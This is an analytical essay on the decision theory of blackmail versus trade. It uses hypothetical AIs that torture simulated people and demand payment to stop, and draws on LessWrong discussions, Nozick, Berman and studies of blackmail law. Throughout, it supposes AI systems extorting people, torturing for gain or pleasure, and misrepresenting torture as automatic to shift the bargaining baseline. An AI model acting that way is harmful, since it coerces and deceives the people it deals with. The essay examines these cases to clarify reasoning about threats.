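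Fred later has nightmares about the simulated people, while Thud apparently doesn't. Fred tells an analyst named Michael that he didn't care about simulated people as a teenager. Michael replies that Fred must have changed his preferences since then and could change them again, and hands him a written procedure for doing so.

Some readers agreed with the story's suggestion. One called it crazy to care about other minds merely because they exist and have experiences like ours. But others showed that simulation isn't essential to the problem. The aliens could physically kidnap 90% of humanity and demand that the remaining 10% kill themselves, or threaten to exterminate China. Someone who didn't care about China would be immune to that threat, just as a rock has no problems because it cares about nothing.

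Changing his preferences would also be an odd way for Fred to get what he wants. If he wants his present preferences satisfied, he has no reason to change them, because the simulated people would go on suffering. If he only wants to end up with satisfied preferences, he might as well choose to prefer the universe exactly as it is. The change might not prevent the threat either, because the aliens could suspect that he still cared and make the threat anyway, with almost no effort. One commenter asked why the story should discredit caring about distant strangers when the problem might be the decision rule under which Fred gives in.

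Another commenter argued that whether one "cares about simulations" is the wrong question, like deciding whether to cross a road by checking if the minute is a prime number instead of looking at the traffic lights. The commenter thought humanity should consider how its readiness to surrender affects the probability that the aliens make their demand. It should refuse if refusing would make the demand sufficiently less likely, and surrender if refusing would make no difference. It should also look for a third option that might influence the aliens, and several readers proposed war. The story doesn't reveal what the aliens would have done if they had expected Thud to go back to bed.

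## Why pay an AI that tortures for enjoyment?

An AI that enjoys torture will start whatever the agent's policy is. If it predicts that the agent will pay, starting gets it 10 and doing nothing gets it 0. If it predicts that the agent will refuse, starting still gets it 3. So a policy of refusing can't prevent the torture. The agent loses 15 if it pays and 100 if it doesn't, so it should pay.

The AI gains too, because it gives up enjoyment worth 3 for a payment worth 10. If neither side had tried to influence the other, the agent would have ended up at −100 and the AI at +3. Payment leaves both better off than that, so this is a positive-sum trade. With the indifferent AI, both would have ended up at 0 without any attempt at influence, and payment leaves the agent 15 worse off than that.

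In Dai's format, the new case is a shorter program:

```
def world():
    agent = -5                     # the AI starts regardless
    if S("offer from an AI that enjoys torture") == "pay":
        agent -= 10
    else:
        agent -= 95
    return agent
```

The earlier program called `predict` and skipped the torture if S would refuse. In this one, refusing never prevents the torture, so S returns "pay". S always gives the same answer to the same input, so the two programs must give it different inputs. For now, we assume the agent knows which AI it is dealing with.

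CDT and TDT give the same answer. A TDT agent doesn't even have to decide whether to treat the torture as a settled fact, because the torture would have started either way. What distinguishes a good policy is how it treats the two AIs together:

| Policy | Agent's result with the indifferent AI | Agent's result with the AI that enjoys torture |
|---|---|---|
| Pay both | −15 | −15 |
| Refuse both | 0 | −100 |
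| Pay only the AI that enjoys torture | 0 | −15 |

A CDT agent follows the first policy. Someone who refuses every demand on principle follows the second, and does very badly against a torturer that wasn't trying to get paid. The 2010 commenters recommended the third.

### What the motive reveals

The agent wants to know what the AI would have done if nobody could pay. The AI's motive matters only as evidence of this. It is good evidence, but an AI that enjoys torture might still not have tortured anyone if nobody could pay.

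Suppose an AI runs simulations for research worth 3 to it, and the simulated people suffer as a side effect. The AI doesn't enjoy their suffering, but it would run the simulations even if no one would pay it to stop, so the agent should pay. Now suppose another AI enjoys torture, but gains only 0.4 from it in total and loses 1 by starting. It would leave the simulated people alone if no one would pay it to stop, so the agent should refuse to pay, even though the AI is sincere when it says it likes torturing people.

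The agent has to ask what the AI would have done at each stage, including after the offer, if it had no buyer, not only why it started. An AI might start torturing for fun, get bored, and continue only because it hopes to be paid to stop. If continuing has any downside for the AI, it will stop once it predicts a refusal. An agent that refuses then loses only the 5 from the period when the AI was enjoying itself, while one that pays loses 15.

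An AI that enjoys torture would accept any payment worth more than 3 to it, but like the indifferent AI, it can ask for almost 95 if it predicts that the agent would pay that much. If other payments, like the payment of 10, are worth the same number of units to each side, an agent that would pay 4 but no more can end up at −9, because the AI prefers 4 to 3. But the AI may be disposed to hold out for a higher price. The argument so far establishes that there is a deal worth making, but doesn't settle who should give way.

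### An AI that adds victims

A harder case is an AI that enjoys torture but does more of it once it learns that someone pays it to stop. Suppose it would torture one billion people for enjoyment. Torturing a second billion would give it no more pleasure and would use computing power worth 1. The agent cares about each billion as much as in the original case.

| Agent's policy | People tortured | Agent | AI |
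|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 for each billion | 2 billion, until payment | −30 | +19 |
| Pay 10 for the first billion only | 1 billion, until payment | −15 | +10 |
| Refuse | 1 billion, to the end | −100 | +3 |

An agent that pays for each billion people gives the AI a reason to create the second billion. If the agent would pay only for the first, creating more people would just leave the AI worse off by 1, so it wouldn't create them. Threatening to torture the second billion is therefore blackmail, even though the AI does enjoy torture. The agent can safely pay to stop only the torture that the AI would have carried out anyway, because that payment doesn't cause more of it.

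In practice the agent may not be able to tell which victims are the extra ones, but it can offer 10 for an end to all the torture, however many people are involved. An AI that created two billion would then collect 10 and be out of pocket by 1, so it would do better with one billion. The payment should not rise with the duration or cruelty of the torture either, since an AI that would have been satisfied with an hour of torture could threaten a year of it.

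A fixed total works only if it is enough to make up for the enjoyment the AI would get from torturing people if nobody would pay it to stop. If that enjoyment is worth 12 to the AI, it will turn down 10 and carry on. The agent therefore needs to know whether the AI enjoys torture and have at least a rough idea of how much.

### Does paying strengthen a torturer?

One might object that the agent is giving resources to an AI that enjoys torturing people. The AI ends up 7 better off than if the agent had refused, and it may do something terrible with the payment.

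The agent can include this in the calculation. Paying leaves it 85 better off than refusing, so it should still pay if the further harm is less than 85. Suppose the AI spends the payment on computing power and tortures another billion people whom the deal doesn't protect, and the agent counts this as a harm of 100. Paying would then lead to −115, and the agent should refuse. If the AI only might do this, the agent should refuse when the probability is above 85%.

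Only harm that the payment makes possible should count against paying. If the AI already has all the computing power it can use, another 10 units may make no difference to anyone else. Even an AI that keeps a promise to give up torture altogether could harm people in other ways or pass the payment on to another torturer. The agent might reduce the danger by paying in something useless for running simulations.

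Payment also encourages torture by AIs that can convincingly pretend to enjoy it, or that can make themselves enjoy it in order to be paid. It doesn't encourage AIs that already enjoy torture, because they would do it anyway, or AIs that the agent can tell only want money, because it would refuse to pay them. Some agents may also hate to see a torturer profit. They can add this to what they lose by paying, but they would have to dislike it by more than 85 for it to outweigh the suffering they could stop.

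### Nozick's neighbor

Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy, drew a very similar distinction decades before the LessWrong thread. In *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks when paying someone not to do something is a "productive exchange".

Nozick imagines a neighbor who plans to build an ugly structure on his own land, which he has a right to do. You pay him not to. Nozick counts this exchange as productive, even though you might have been better off if the neighbor had never existed. Now suppose the neighbor doesn't want the structure and made the plan only so that you would pay him to drop it. Nozick counts this exchange as unproductive, because it only relieves you of a threat that wouldn't have existed if you couldn't have paid to remove it. He thinks the same applies if the neighbor offers the deal to other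 people on the street.

His test is to suppose everyone knew the exchange was impossible. The first neighbor would build and you would be stuck with the view, but the second wouldn't bother, so you would lose nothing. In the torture case, making payment impossible lowers the agent's result from −15 to −100 with the AI that enjoys torture, and raises it from −15 to 0 with the indifferent AI.

Nozick also compares the buyer's position with how things would be if the seller had nothing to do with him. The agent would be better off without either AI, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between them. Whether a proposal counts as a threat depends on the baseline used, but to predict what refusal would achieve, the agent needs to consider what would happen if payment were impossible.

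Even this test doesn't always follow the seller's motive. In *Blackmail*, the legal theorist Mitchell Berman (2011) describes a man who leaves his mistress. She decides to tell his wife about the affair, but then sells his love letters to a firm of professional blackmailers, who sell them to him. The firm cares only about money, but the man may be better off because it exists, since the mistress would otherwise have told his wife. Similarly, an indifferent AI might buy a billion victims from an AI that enjoys torturing them, then ask the agent for 10 to let them go. If the agent would refuse, the indifferent AI won't buy the victims, and the AI that enjoys torturing them will continue. The agent should therefore pay, even though the indifferent AI only wants the payment.

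Nozick is stricter about price than the agent. He thinks that someone who is paid to keep quiet may charge only for what he gives up by doing so. A writer who finds damaging material about someone may ask for the royalties he would lose by leaving it out, but not for the most that the person would pay. In a footnote, Nozick adds that a sadistic racketeer who enjoys his work can't charge for the pleasure he gives up, because what he threatens is forbidden whether or not he charges for holding back. By the same reasoning, an AI that enjoys torture is not entitled to 3, because it has no right to torture anyone, whereas the neighbor has a right to build his structure.

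The agent can agree with all of this and still pay because 15 is less than 100, without thinking that the AI deserves anything.

Many of Nozick's readers took him to be arguing that the law should ban blackmail because it is unproductive. Berman reports a general view that such a ban would fit poorly with Nozick's libertarian principles, and he doubts that Nozick meant to argue for it. Berman thinks Nozick used the test to work out how much compensation people should get when the state forbids them to do something risky. The criticism doesn't affect the agent, which uses the test to find out what refusing would change, not what the law should forbid.

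### Does a bad motive make blackmail wrong?

Motive plays a different part in Berman's own theory, which he first set out in *The Evidentiary Theory of Blackmail* (1998). He was trying to solve a legal puzzle. It is usually legal to tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, or to keep quiet about it, but it is a crime to demand $10,000 from the husband for keeping quiet. Legal writers often reserve the word "blackmail" for threats to do something permissible, as in this case, and call threats to do something already wrong "extortion".

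Berman answers that an act can be wrong because of the beliefs or motives of the person doing it, and that making a threat is evidence of those beliefs or motives. Suppose an acquaintance finds out about the affair and asks the husband for money. The acquaintance ought to have thought seriously about whether the wife should know. If he concluded that she should, he is offering to do wrong by staying silent. If he concluded that she shouldn't, he is threatening to do wrong by telling her.

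Berman thinks the second is much more likely. It takes effort to work out that telling her would be right, and a man willing to sell his silence had little reason to make that effort. The size of his demand also suggests he knew the husband would suffer badly if the news came out. So the man is probably threatening to cause harm he doesn't believe is justified, and threatening to wrong someone unless they pay is coercion.

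This inference can fail. Berman describes a blackmailer who is a close friend of his victim's wife and believes she has a strong claim to know her husband's secret. He demands money because his child needs an emergency operation and he has no other way to pay for it. When the husband refuses, the blackmailer tells her everything and is partly relieved to have done his duty. Berman accepts that the blackmailer does nothing wrong by telling her, even though he had tried to sell his silence.

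The 1998 version relied on motives, but Berman now prefers beliefs, because someone might know he has a duty to tell the wife and still tell her out of spite. Spite makes him blameworthy, but he may not have wronged the husband, and coercion seems to require a threat to wrong somebody.

Berman infers from the proposal what the blackmailer believes or wants, and those beliefs or motives then help to make the threatened act wrong. The agent reasons in the opposite direction, from what the AI wants to what it would have done if nobody would pay it to stop. The agent doesn't need a theory of why the threat is wrong, because torture is wrong whatever the torturer's reasons, and both AIs are guilty of it.

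The two uses of motive can conflict. Suppose the acquaintance hates the husband and would happily ruin his marriage for nothing. On the motive version of Berman's theory, this malice makes the disclosure wrong, but it also gives the husband a better reason to pay, because a reputation for refusing blackmail wouldn't have protected him. Likewise, the agent should pay the AI that tortures for pleasure, even though its motive is perhaps the worst imaginable.

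Another of Berman's examples shows that refusing to pay can be a good policy even toward someone who has done nothing wrong. A man is about to take an old lawnmower to the dump when a collector walks up. The man would gladly give it away if he couldn't sell it, but he asks for $100. Berman uses the example against the legal scholar Scott Altman, who suggested that a proposal is coercive if the person making it would otherwise have provided the benefit, or withheld the harm, for nothing. (Altman added that it had to be important to the recipient.) Berman thinks it implausible that the man wrongs the collector by naming a price, and he seems right. Still, if the man could tell that this collector never pays for lawnmowers, he would give the collector the mower for free.

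The legal scholar Peter Westen objects to giving motive so much weight in the law of blackmail. In *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012), he argues that many supposedly puzzling cases are ordinary extortion, because the threatened act is already unlawful even if it isn't a crime. Some real puzzles remain, such as a threat to reveal a celebrity's affair when both revealing it and keeping quiet would be lawful. He thinks lawmakers punish these threats because of an intuition that a person who reasonably believes he is choosing the lesser evil is still culpable if his purpose is to inflict the harm. The same intuition lies behind the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Westen accepts that purpose and motive matter elsewhere in law and morals, but thinks they are misapplied here.

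This is a problem for Berman, who considers double effect related to his own view, but not for the agent. If Westen is right, a blackmailer's motive may be irrelevant to whether he should go to prison, but his victim can still use it to judge whether the blackmailer would have carried out the threat without any prospect of payment.

### What ordinary people think

Writers on blackmail often appeal to intuitions that they assume everyone shares. Robinson, Cahill and Bartels tested this assumption in *Competing Theories of Blackmail* (2010). They recruited 129 people, with an average age of 25, through flyers and an email list. Each participant read eleven short scenarios in which Brian makes a demand of Victor, and rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). Participants also answered questions about each scenario, including whether Brian's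 main reason for carrying out his threat would be wrongful.

The researchers had included two scenarios to which they thought there was a clear answer, one for liability and one against. They left out 35 people who gave the wrong answer to at least one of these, which left 94. The averages were:

| Brian's demand | What he will do otherwise | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Report that Victor killed a man (clear case for liability) | +2.5 |
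| Cut down an ugly tree | Post photos of Victor having sex | +2.3 |
| $500 | Report Victor for cheating in a police entrance exam | +1.6 |
| $1 | Report that Victor killed a man | +1.5 |
| $10,000 | Reveal that Victor's expensive cupcakes come from a cheap mix | +1.3 |
| $1,000 | Tell an anti-smoking employer that Victor smokes | +0.7 |
| $4,000 for work already done | Publish a damaging biography of Victor | +0.2 |
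| A penalty for missed mortgage payments | Foreclose on Victor's house | −0.5 |
| Withdraw from the police application | Report Victor for cheating in the exam | −1.1 |
| Come to work sober, get treatment and give to charity | Report Victor's drinking to management | −1.6 |
| $1,000 for damage to Brian's car | Sue Victor for the damage (clear case against liability) | −2.5 |

The most useful comparison is between the two exam scenarios, in which Brian has the same evidence and makes the same threat. People wanted to hold him liable when he asked for $500 but not when he asked Victor to withdraw. They also thought his reason for exposing Victor would be wrongful only in the first case. This fits Berman's theory well, though Brian's demands differ between the scenarios, as well as his motives.

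Berman's theory matched the participants' verdicts in nine of ten scenarios, excluding the biography, where the average was too close to zero to count either way. The rival theories matched between six and eight, with the lowest score for George Fletcher's theory that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer can keep demanding more. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, matched all ten. These scores slightly overstate how well every theory did, because two of the ten scenarios were the clear cases, and the researchers had already removed everyone who disagreed about those.

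The biography resembles Nozick's example of the writer, though Brian asks to be paid for his expenses and past work instead of lost royalties. About 49% of participants would have held him liable and 35% wouldn't, with the rest unsure. People don't generally seem to share Nozick's idea of a fair price for silence.

Berman's theory failed in the mortgage scenario. Brian works for the bank, which has authorized him to refinance Victor's loan or impose the penalty. He loves Victor's wife and hopes she will leave Victor if he loses the house. Participants agreed that this was a wrongful reason to foreclose, but 51% opposed liability, 40% favored it and 9% were undecided. (These percentages, like those for the biography, fit all 129 participants, not the 94 the researchers kept.) In *Testing Competing Theories*, Robinson (2013) later summarized the study as showing that people object to a blackmailer's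 bad faith or improper motives. That summary needs qualifying, because most participants didn't consider a bad motive enough for liability when Brian was otherwise entitled to do what he did.

The study was about whether Brian deserved punishment. Whether Victor should pay him is a separate question, and the answers can differ. In the mortgage scenario, Brian wants Victor to lose the house and assumes Victor can't afford the penalty. A reputation for refusing to pay wouldn't protect Victor, because Brian is hoping he will refuse. Victor should pay if he can find the money and the house is worth more to him than the penalty, whatever he thinks of Brian.

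## How can a threat be told from an offer?

Yudkowsky's rule, to ignore blackmail and accept positive-sum trades, helps only someone who can tell them apart. The same words can express a threat or an offer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Either way, the listener dies unless she pays. But she would have been fine without the robber, whereas she would have died anyway without the drug company. To see the difference, we need a baseline, the outcome against which we judge whether a proposal harms or benefits her.

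In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Nesov described how a default outcome is usually used to tell a threat from an offer. Blackmail leaves the victim with two options that are both worse for her than the default, while ordinary bargaining gives her options that are better than the default. Nesov then asked why the default should matter, since it can no longer happen once the blackmailer has acted. But without a default, refraining from harm can't be distinguished from doing good, so leaving someone's car undamaged would count as charity.

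### Each side going about its own business

In the 2010 thread, Dai suggested using the outcome in which each side pursues its own goals without trying to influence or threaten the other, or to cooperate with it. In the argument over paperclips, a friendly AI in that outcome would make as many paperclips as it would if the other side didn't want any.

By this standard the indifferent AI is making a threat, since the baseline is 0, and the AI that enjoys torture is making an offer, since the baseline is −100.

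Dai hadn't worked out whether anyone could define this baseline rigorously. Nesov thought it was possible in special cases. If both sides are physical creatures, for instance, we can ask how one would behave if the other disappeared. But he didn't see why a fact about that imaginary world should be the baseline for the real one. He thought that people treat doing nothing as special and that decision theory gives no reason to. Dai answered that his baseline was the real world with one thing changed, and conceded that he chose which thing to change only by intuition.

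The choice of baseline matters if the AI has feelings about the agent. Suppose it tortures simulated people to spite the agent, and would do so even if the agent had nothing to pay with. If the agent didn't exist, or didn't care about simulated people, the AI would have no reason to torture them. Measured against either of those worlds, its offer to stop for 10 is a threat. But refusing wouldn't prevent the torture, and would leave the agent at −100 instead of −15. The agent should measure the offer against a world in which it still exists and still cares, but the AI isn't looking for payment. The phrase "own business" doesn't identify that world, because this AI's own business includes upsetting the agent.

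The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a more exact test in 1975, which *Coercive Offers* sets out in symbols. Let *a* be how well off the recipient is if she complies, *b* how well off she is if she doesn't, and *n* how well off she would have been without the proposal. The proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*, and a mixture called a "throffer" if *a* > *n* > *b*.

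With the indifferent AI, *n* depends on how much of the AI's behavior we remove. If we remove the whole plan to get paid, *n* is 0 and the proposal is a threat. If we remove only the message, which arrives after the torture has begun, the torture may continue, in which case *n* is −100 and the proposal is an offer. So the agent has to calculate *n* with the whole plan removed.

An AI that adds a second billion victims to raise its income is making a throffer. If it demands 10 for each billion, the agent gets −30 by paying and −200 by refusing, whereas it would have gotten −100 if the AI had never thought of payment. But calling this a throffer doesn't show that the agent should pay for the first billion only.

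*Coercive Offers* objects to Steiner's conditions because people can make offers not worth taking. If the AI that enjoys torture asked for 96, paying would leave the agent at −101, slightly worse than refusing. That is a bad offer, but it meets none of the three conditions.

### If the AI thought the agent couldn't respond

A commenter under Nesov's post suggested asking what the other side would do if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives. The commenter's example was a child drowning in a pond, whom a bystander will rescue only for $1,000. An ordinary person who thought you couldn't respond would just save the child, so his demand is blackmail. A paperclip maximizer would let the child drown, so the same demand from it is a trade.

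Others doubted that the idea made sense. One asked what an agent that can't respond to incentives does respond to, and suggested a random number generator. Another asked which action counts as not responding, since someone might give away $1,000 by default.

Another problem arises if the agent can retaliate, which the original dilemma rules out. Imagine an AI that would enjoy torturing people but holds back for fear of the agent, and now demands 10 to keep holding back. If it thought the agent couldn't respond to anything, it would start torturing at once, so the baseline is −100 and its demand counts as an offer. But an agent that retaliates and never pays would have stayed at 0. The baseline is too low because it leaves out the agent's power to retaliate as well as its power to pay.

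A narrower version avoids this. A commenter on Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* proposed asking what would happen if the other side didn't think extortion or trade was possible. The frightened AI would still be afraid but would torture nobody, so its demand is a threat. This test is close to Nozick's test for productive exchange. Someone replied that it was a good way to define the default but might be hard to evaluate honestly.

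### A reputation for refusing

The same commenter also proposed a test that doesn't need a default. An interaction is extortion if the target is better off when others know it won't respond, and trade if the target is better off when they know it will. By this test, the indifferent AI is an extorter and the AI that enjoys torture is a trader. The spiteful AI is also a trader, because a reputation for refusing wouldn't stop it, so the agent should pay it.

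This partly answers Nesov. In the discussion of his post, someone asked why, if we may compare blackmail with a default that can't happen, we shouldn't also compare it with the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, handing over $1,000. The reply was that a convincing commitment to refuse would have prevented the blackmail, but no commitment could bring the Monster into existence. The same person added that she would want a threatener to pick someone else but a trader to pick her.

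The test is harder to apply when the AI has other targets. Armstrong notes that an extorter with twenty victims may be glad if one resists, because punishing that one keeps the other nineteen in line. A trader who wrecks deals has no such advantage, because the other customers go elsewhere. Suppose the indifferent AI approaches twenty agents and would torture a refuser's people as an example to the rest. An agent known for refusing then ends up at −100, and its own best policy may be to pay. All twenty would be better off if none of them would pay. The same demand can therefore count as a trade for each agent and as extortion for the group under this test.

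### Armstrong's game tree

Armstrong's post models extortion as a game with up to three moves. The extorter can leave the default in place or make a threat. If he threatens, the victim surrenders or resists. If she resists, he carries out the threat or backs down.

To make this extortion, Armstrong requires several things of the payoffs. The running example has numbers for everything except backing down, where the AI starts the torture, meets a refusal and stops unpaid. The agent would then have lost 5, the indifferent AI would have lost 1, and the AI that enjoys torture would be at 0. If the default is no torture, the conditions come out as follows:

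| Condition | Indifferent AI | AI that enjoys torture |
|---|---|---|
| The AI likes surrender best | Yes (+9) | Yes (+10) |
| Surrender is worse for the agent than the default | Yes (−15 against 0) | Yes (−15 against 0) |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the AI than the default | Yes (−1 against 0) | No (+3 against 0) |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the AI than backing down | No (−1 either way) | No (+3 against 0) |
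| Carrying out the threat is worse for the agent than the default | Yes (−100 against 0) | Yes (−100 against 0) |

The AI that enjoys torture isn't an extorter, because it would rather torture than do nothing. Treating torture as the default leads to the same conclusion, because surrendering then leaves the agent better off than the default. But the indifferent AI isn't quite an extorter either. It uses all the computing power it needs at the start, so by the time the agent refuses, it has no reason to prefer backing down. If each further hour of torture used a little more computing power, the AI would meet every condition for extortion. Surely the classification shouldn't depend on so small a difference.

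A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a later LessWrong post, proposed a simpler condition. A demand is a threat only if carrying out the threatened act leaves the threatener worse off than never having made the demand. Otherwise it is a promise to do what suits him. The commenter warned that anyone who ignored such promises as well as threats would soon lose their house, because a bank repossesses houses for its own benefit. By this test, the indifferent AI is making a threat because it ends at −1, and the AI that enjoys torture is making a promise because it ends at +3. The test works unless the threatener is a middleman, like Berman's firm that bought the love letters. A middleman loses what he paid if the target refuses, but the target may fare worse with the original owner.

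Even with better conditions, the tree needs a default, and Armstrong thinks people find extortion hard to identify because they disagree over defaults. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was that countries may station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were heading for the American blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and hardly anything counts as extortion compared with that.

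Negotiators know this and try to move the default. Armstrong gives the example of an envoy who says he has no objection himself but isn't sure he can control his army when it arrives. The indifferent AI could likewise claim that the torture is an automatic process that would take some trouble to stop. If the agent believes this, it will take −100 as the default and regard stopping the torture for 10 as a favor.

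The tree also doesn't separate bad demands from good ones. Armstrong notes that many boycotts in the civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on the default. A commenter under Nesov's post pointed out that another payoff-based definition made punishing criminals a form of blackmail. The commenter proposed exempting threats that social conventions make legitimate. That exemption may match how people use the word "blackmail", but an agent can't use it to work out what refusing would achieve.

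### The Baron's sandal

Armstrong tried to find counterexamples to the usual definition of blackmail in a comic story about the Countess and her lover, Baron Chastity. In the first case, a clear example of blackmail, the Baron threatens to publish their letters unless she gives him a vase. Publication would embarrass him too, so the plan makes sense only as a way to get the vase, and she would much prefer that he couldn't do it.

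Then the Countess acquires the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers seeing the right one in a shop and hurries to buy it so he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for it himself, so buying it makes sense only if she will pay him. She would prefer that he didn't buy it, because she would have bought it herself. His plan has every feature that made the letters blackmail, but buying something to resell it is ordinary trade.

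Suppose the shop charges 5 silver pieces for the sandal and the Baron would charge 40. If the Countess never buys from people who buy things first to resell to her, and the Baron knows this, he leaves the sandal in the shop and she pays 5. Her reputation for refusing saves her 35 silver pieces, so the Baron's offer counts as extortion under the reputation test. It also counts as extortion under Armstrong's tree, if backing down means letting her have the sandal for 5. This sounds wrong as a description of shopkeeping, but it may be best to accept it because the Countess does better by treating the offer as extortion.

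Later the Baron has the god Hephaestus make a new sandal, which leaves Hephaestus too busy to serve anyone else for a while. If the Countess would have ordered one herself, the Baron is again in her way. If she would never have thought of it, the sandal exists only because he hoped to sell it to her, and she should want him to know that she will buy. Whether she should want this depends on whether she could have had the sandal without him, not on his motive, which is the same in both cases.

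The Baron has now spent 19.98 silver pieces, and he publicly commits to accepting no less than 20. If he breaks his word, his assistant is to kill his prized combat kangaroo. He would profit at 19.99, so the commitment is useful only for getting more out of the Countess, and she would rather he hadn't made it. That makes it look like a threat, but most sellers also have a lowest price.

Both descriptions fit, because the Countess could compare the deal with either of two alternatives. Buying at 20 is a gain over having no sandal, but the commitment costs her a hundredth of a silver piece compared with buying at 19.99, so the trade includes a small threat. The threat is much larger if the AI that enjoys torture commits itself to a price of 94. Paying leaves the agent at −99, just better than the −100 it would get with a reputation for refusing everything. A reputation for paying 4 and no more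 could have left it at −9, provided the AI hadn't already committed itself. So before using the reputation test, the agent has to decide whether it would be refusing any deal at all or only this price.

### Harm chosen because the agent minds

Yudkowsky's *Planecrash*, a work of fiction, relies heavily on the idea that rational agents don't give in to threats. One reader interpreted a threat in the story as an act that someone chooses because it lowers another's utility. Under this definition, building an interstellar highway through an inhabited planet isn't a threat if the builders chose that route because it is the fastest, however much the inhabitants object. It becomes a threat if the builders would have gone around the planet had its inhabitants not minded.

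Another reader distinguished threats from offers by whether the speaker would want to follow through. In the story, Keltham tells the gods that he will destroy the world unless they reduce the suffering in it. By this test he isn't making a threat, because he sincerely prefers destroying the world to leaving it as it is. A god who liked the existing world would be making a threat if it said the same thing.

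Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) separates threats from warnings in a similar way. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the article, describes an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open, or doesn't care, and says this to influence the vote, he is threatening them. If he would close anyway and is only letting them know, he is warning them. The disputed case is an employer who really would close, but says so to influence the vote. On Nozick's view this is a warning, because influencing the workers is his reason for making the announcement, not for closing. The AI that enjoys torture is like this last employer, and the indifferent AI is like the employer who doesn't care whether he stays open.

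The spiteful AI is a counterexample to the first reader's definition. It tortures people because the agent minds, but the agent should still pay.

A different problem appears in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky's solution, which *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends, is to accept a fair split and sometimes reject an unfair one. If the proposer keeps $6 and offers $4, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. When the responder rejects, she gives up $4 to follow a policy that works only because the proposer wants the money. Her policy looks like a threat by the first reader's definition. We could say that enforcing a fair division doesn't count, but then we need to know what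 is fair before we can recognize a threat.

The agent's own policy of refusing to pay also looks like a threat. In game theory, a threat is usually a declaration that one will respond to some act in a way that hurts both sides. Once the torture has begun, refusing leaves the agent 85 worse off than paying would, and it leaves the indifferent AI 10 worse off. To distinguish the agent from the blackmailer, we have to compare each outcome with a baseline in which the two never met. An AI that gives in to the agent's policy ends up at 0, the same as its baseline, while an agent that gives in to the AI ends up 15 below its own.

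### The slave and the daily beating

The best-known example in Nozick's article is a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner says he won't beat the slave tomorrow if, and only if, the slave performs some task. Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that whether this is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. The statistical baseline is what normally happens, and since the slave is normally beaten, the owner is making an offer. The moral baseline is what ought to happen, and since nobody should beat the slave or own him, the owner is making a threat.

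Neither baseline works for an AI that tortures its victims every day. Under the statistical baseline, both AIs are making offers, even if the indifferent AI has tortured daily for years only in the hope of being paid. A blackmailer could therefore turn any threat into an offer by carrying it out often enough beforehand. Under the moral baseline, both AIs are making threats, because neither is morally permitted to torture anyone. An agent that refused every such threat would end up at −100 when facing the AI that enjoys torture.

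When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a world without beatings, so he has received a threat. The agent would also prefer a world without torture, so this gives the same unhelpful result as the moral baseline. The philosopher Michael Gorr thought that if preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would make it coercive to fire workers who shirk, since they would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. Gorr's view also covers a much milder analogue of the AI that enjoys torture. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, Smith coerces him by offering to stop for a fee.

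Philosophers of coercion, though, want to know when pressure makes consent invalid or excuses a person for what she did. The slave may have been coerced and still have been right to do the task, because the beatings had nothing to do with his behavior and a reputation for defiance wouldn't have prevented any of them.

### Is "blackmail" only a name for the verdict?

Nesov's own hypothesis was that the property these tests are meant to detect doesn't exist. He suggested that "blackmail" is the feeling of your mind recommending that you not cooperate. Your mind has solved a hard problem by methods you can't observe, and you experience the answer as a property of the situation. If so, an agent can't justify refusing a demand by calling it blackmail, because that only restates its decision to refuse. The rule against giving in to blackmail would then leave the difficult part, deciding which demands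 to refuse, to intuition.

Theories of coercion that rely on a moral baseline face a similar complaint. Kiener reports that critics call them circular and say they explain things in the wrong order. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, notes that people object to coercion because they think it undermines freedom. If we must decide whether an act is wrong before we can recognize it as coercion, we can't then use coercion to explain why the act is wrong.

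The reputation test avoids this circularity because the agent can apply it without first deciding what counts as blackmail. The agent works out what the AI would do if the agent would pay and what the AI would do if the agent would refuse, then compares the results. The agent can be mistaken about what the AI would do. With the indifferent AI, an agent that would pay gets −15 and one that would refuse gets 0, which is the reason to refuse. Calling this blackmail adds nothing to that reason. A commenter who offered Nesov a similar definition remarked that it made the advice not to respond to blackmail rather tautological.

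Dai's baseline and Armstrong's tree aren't circular either, since someone can apply them without knowing whether to refuse. But for the same reason, they don't explain why anyone should refuse what they classify as a threat. Usually, the reason is that refusing would have prevented the threat. When that isn't true, as with the spiteful AI or the middleman, an agent that follows the classification gets a worse outcome, so these tests are better used as quick guesses at the result of the comparison.

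The comparison isn't fully understood. An agent that has watched the torture begin must still work out what the AI would have done if the agent's policy had been different. Nesov's underlying question was how to reason correctly about situations one knows to be impossible. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, someone asked whether anyone could state a logical decision theory precisely enough to derive its recommendations mathematically. Another commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying at a party about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

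## Why does it matter how the AI came to enjoy torture?

An agent that refuses blackmailers but pays AIs that enjoy torture gives the indifferent AI a reason to learn to enjoy it.

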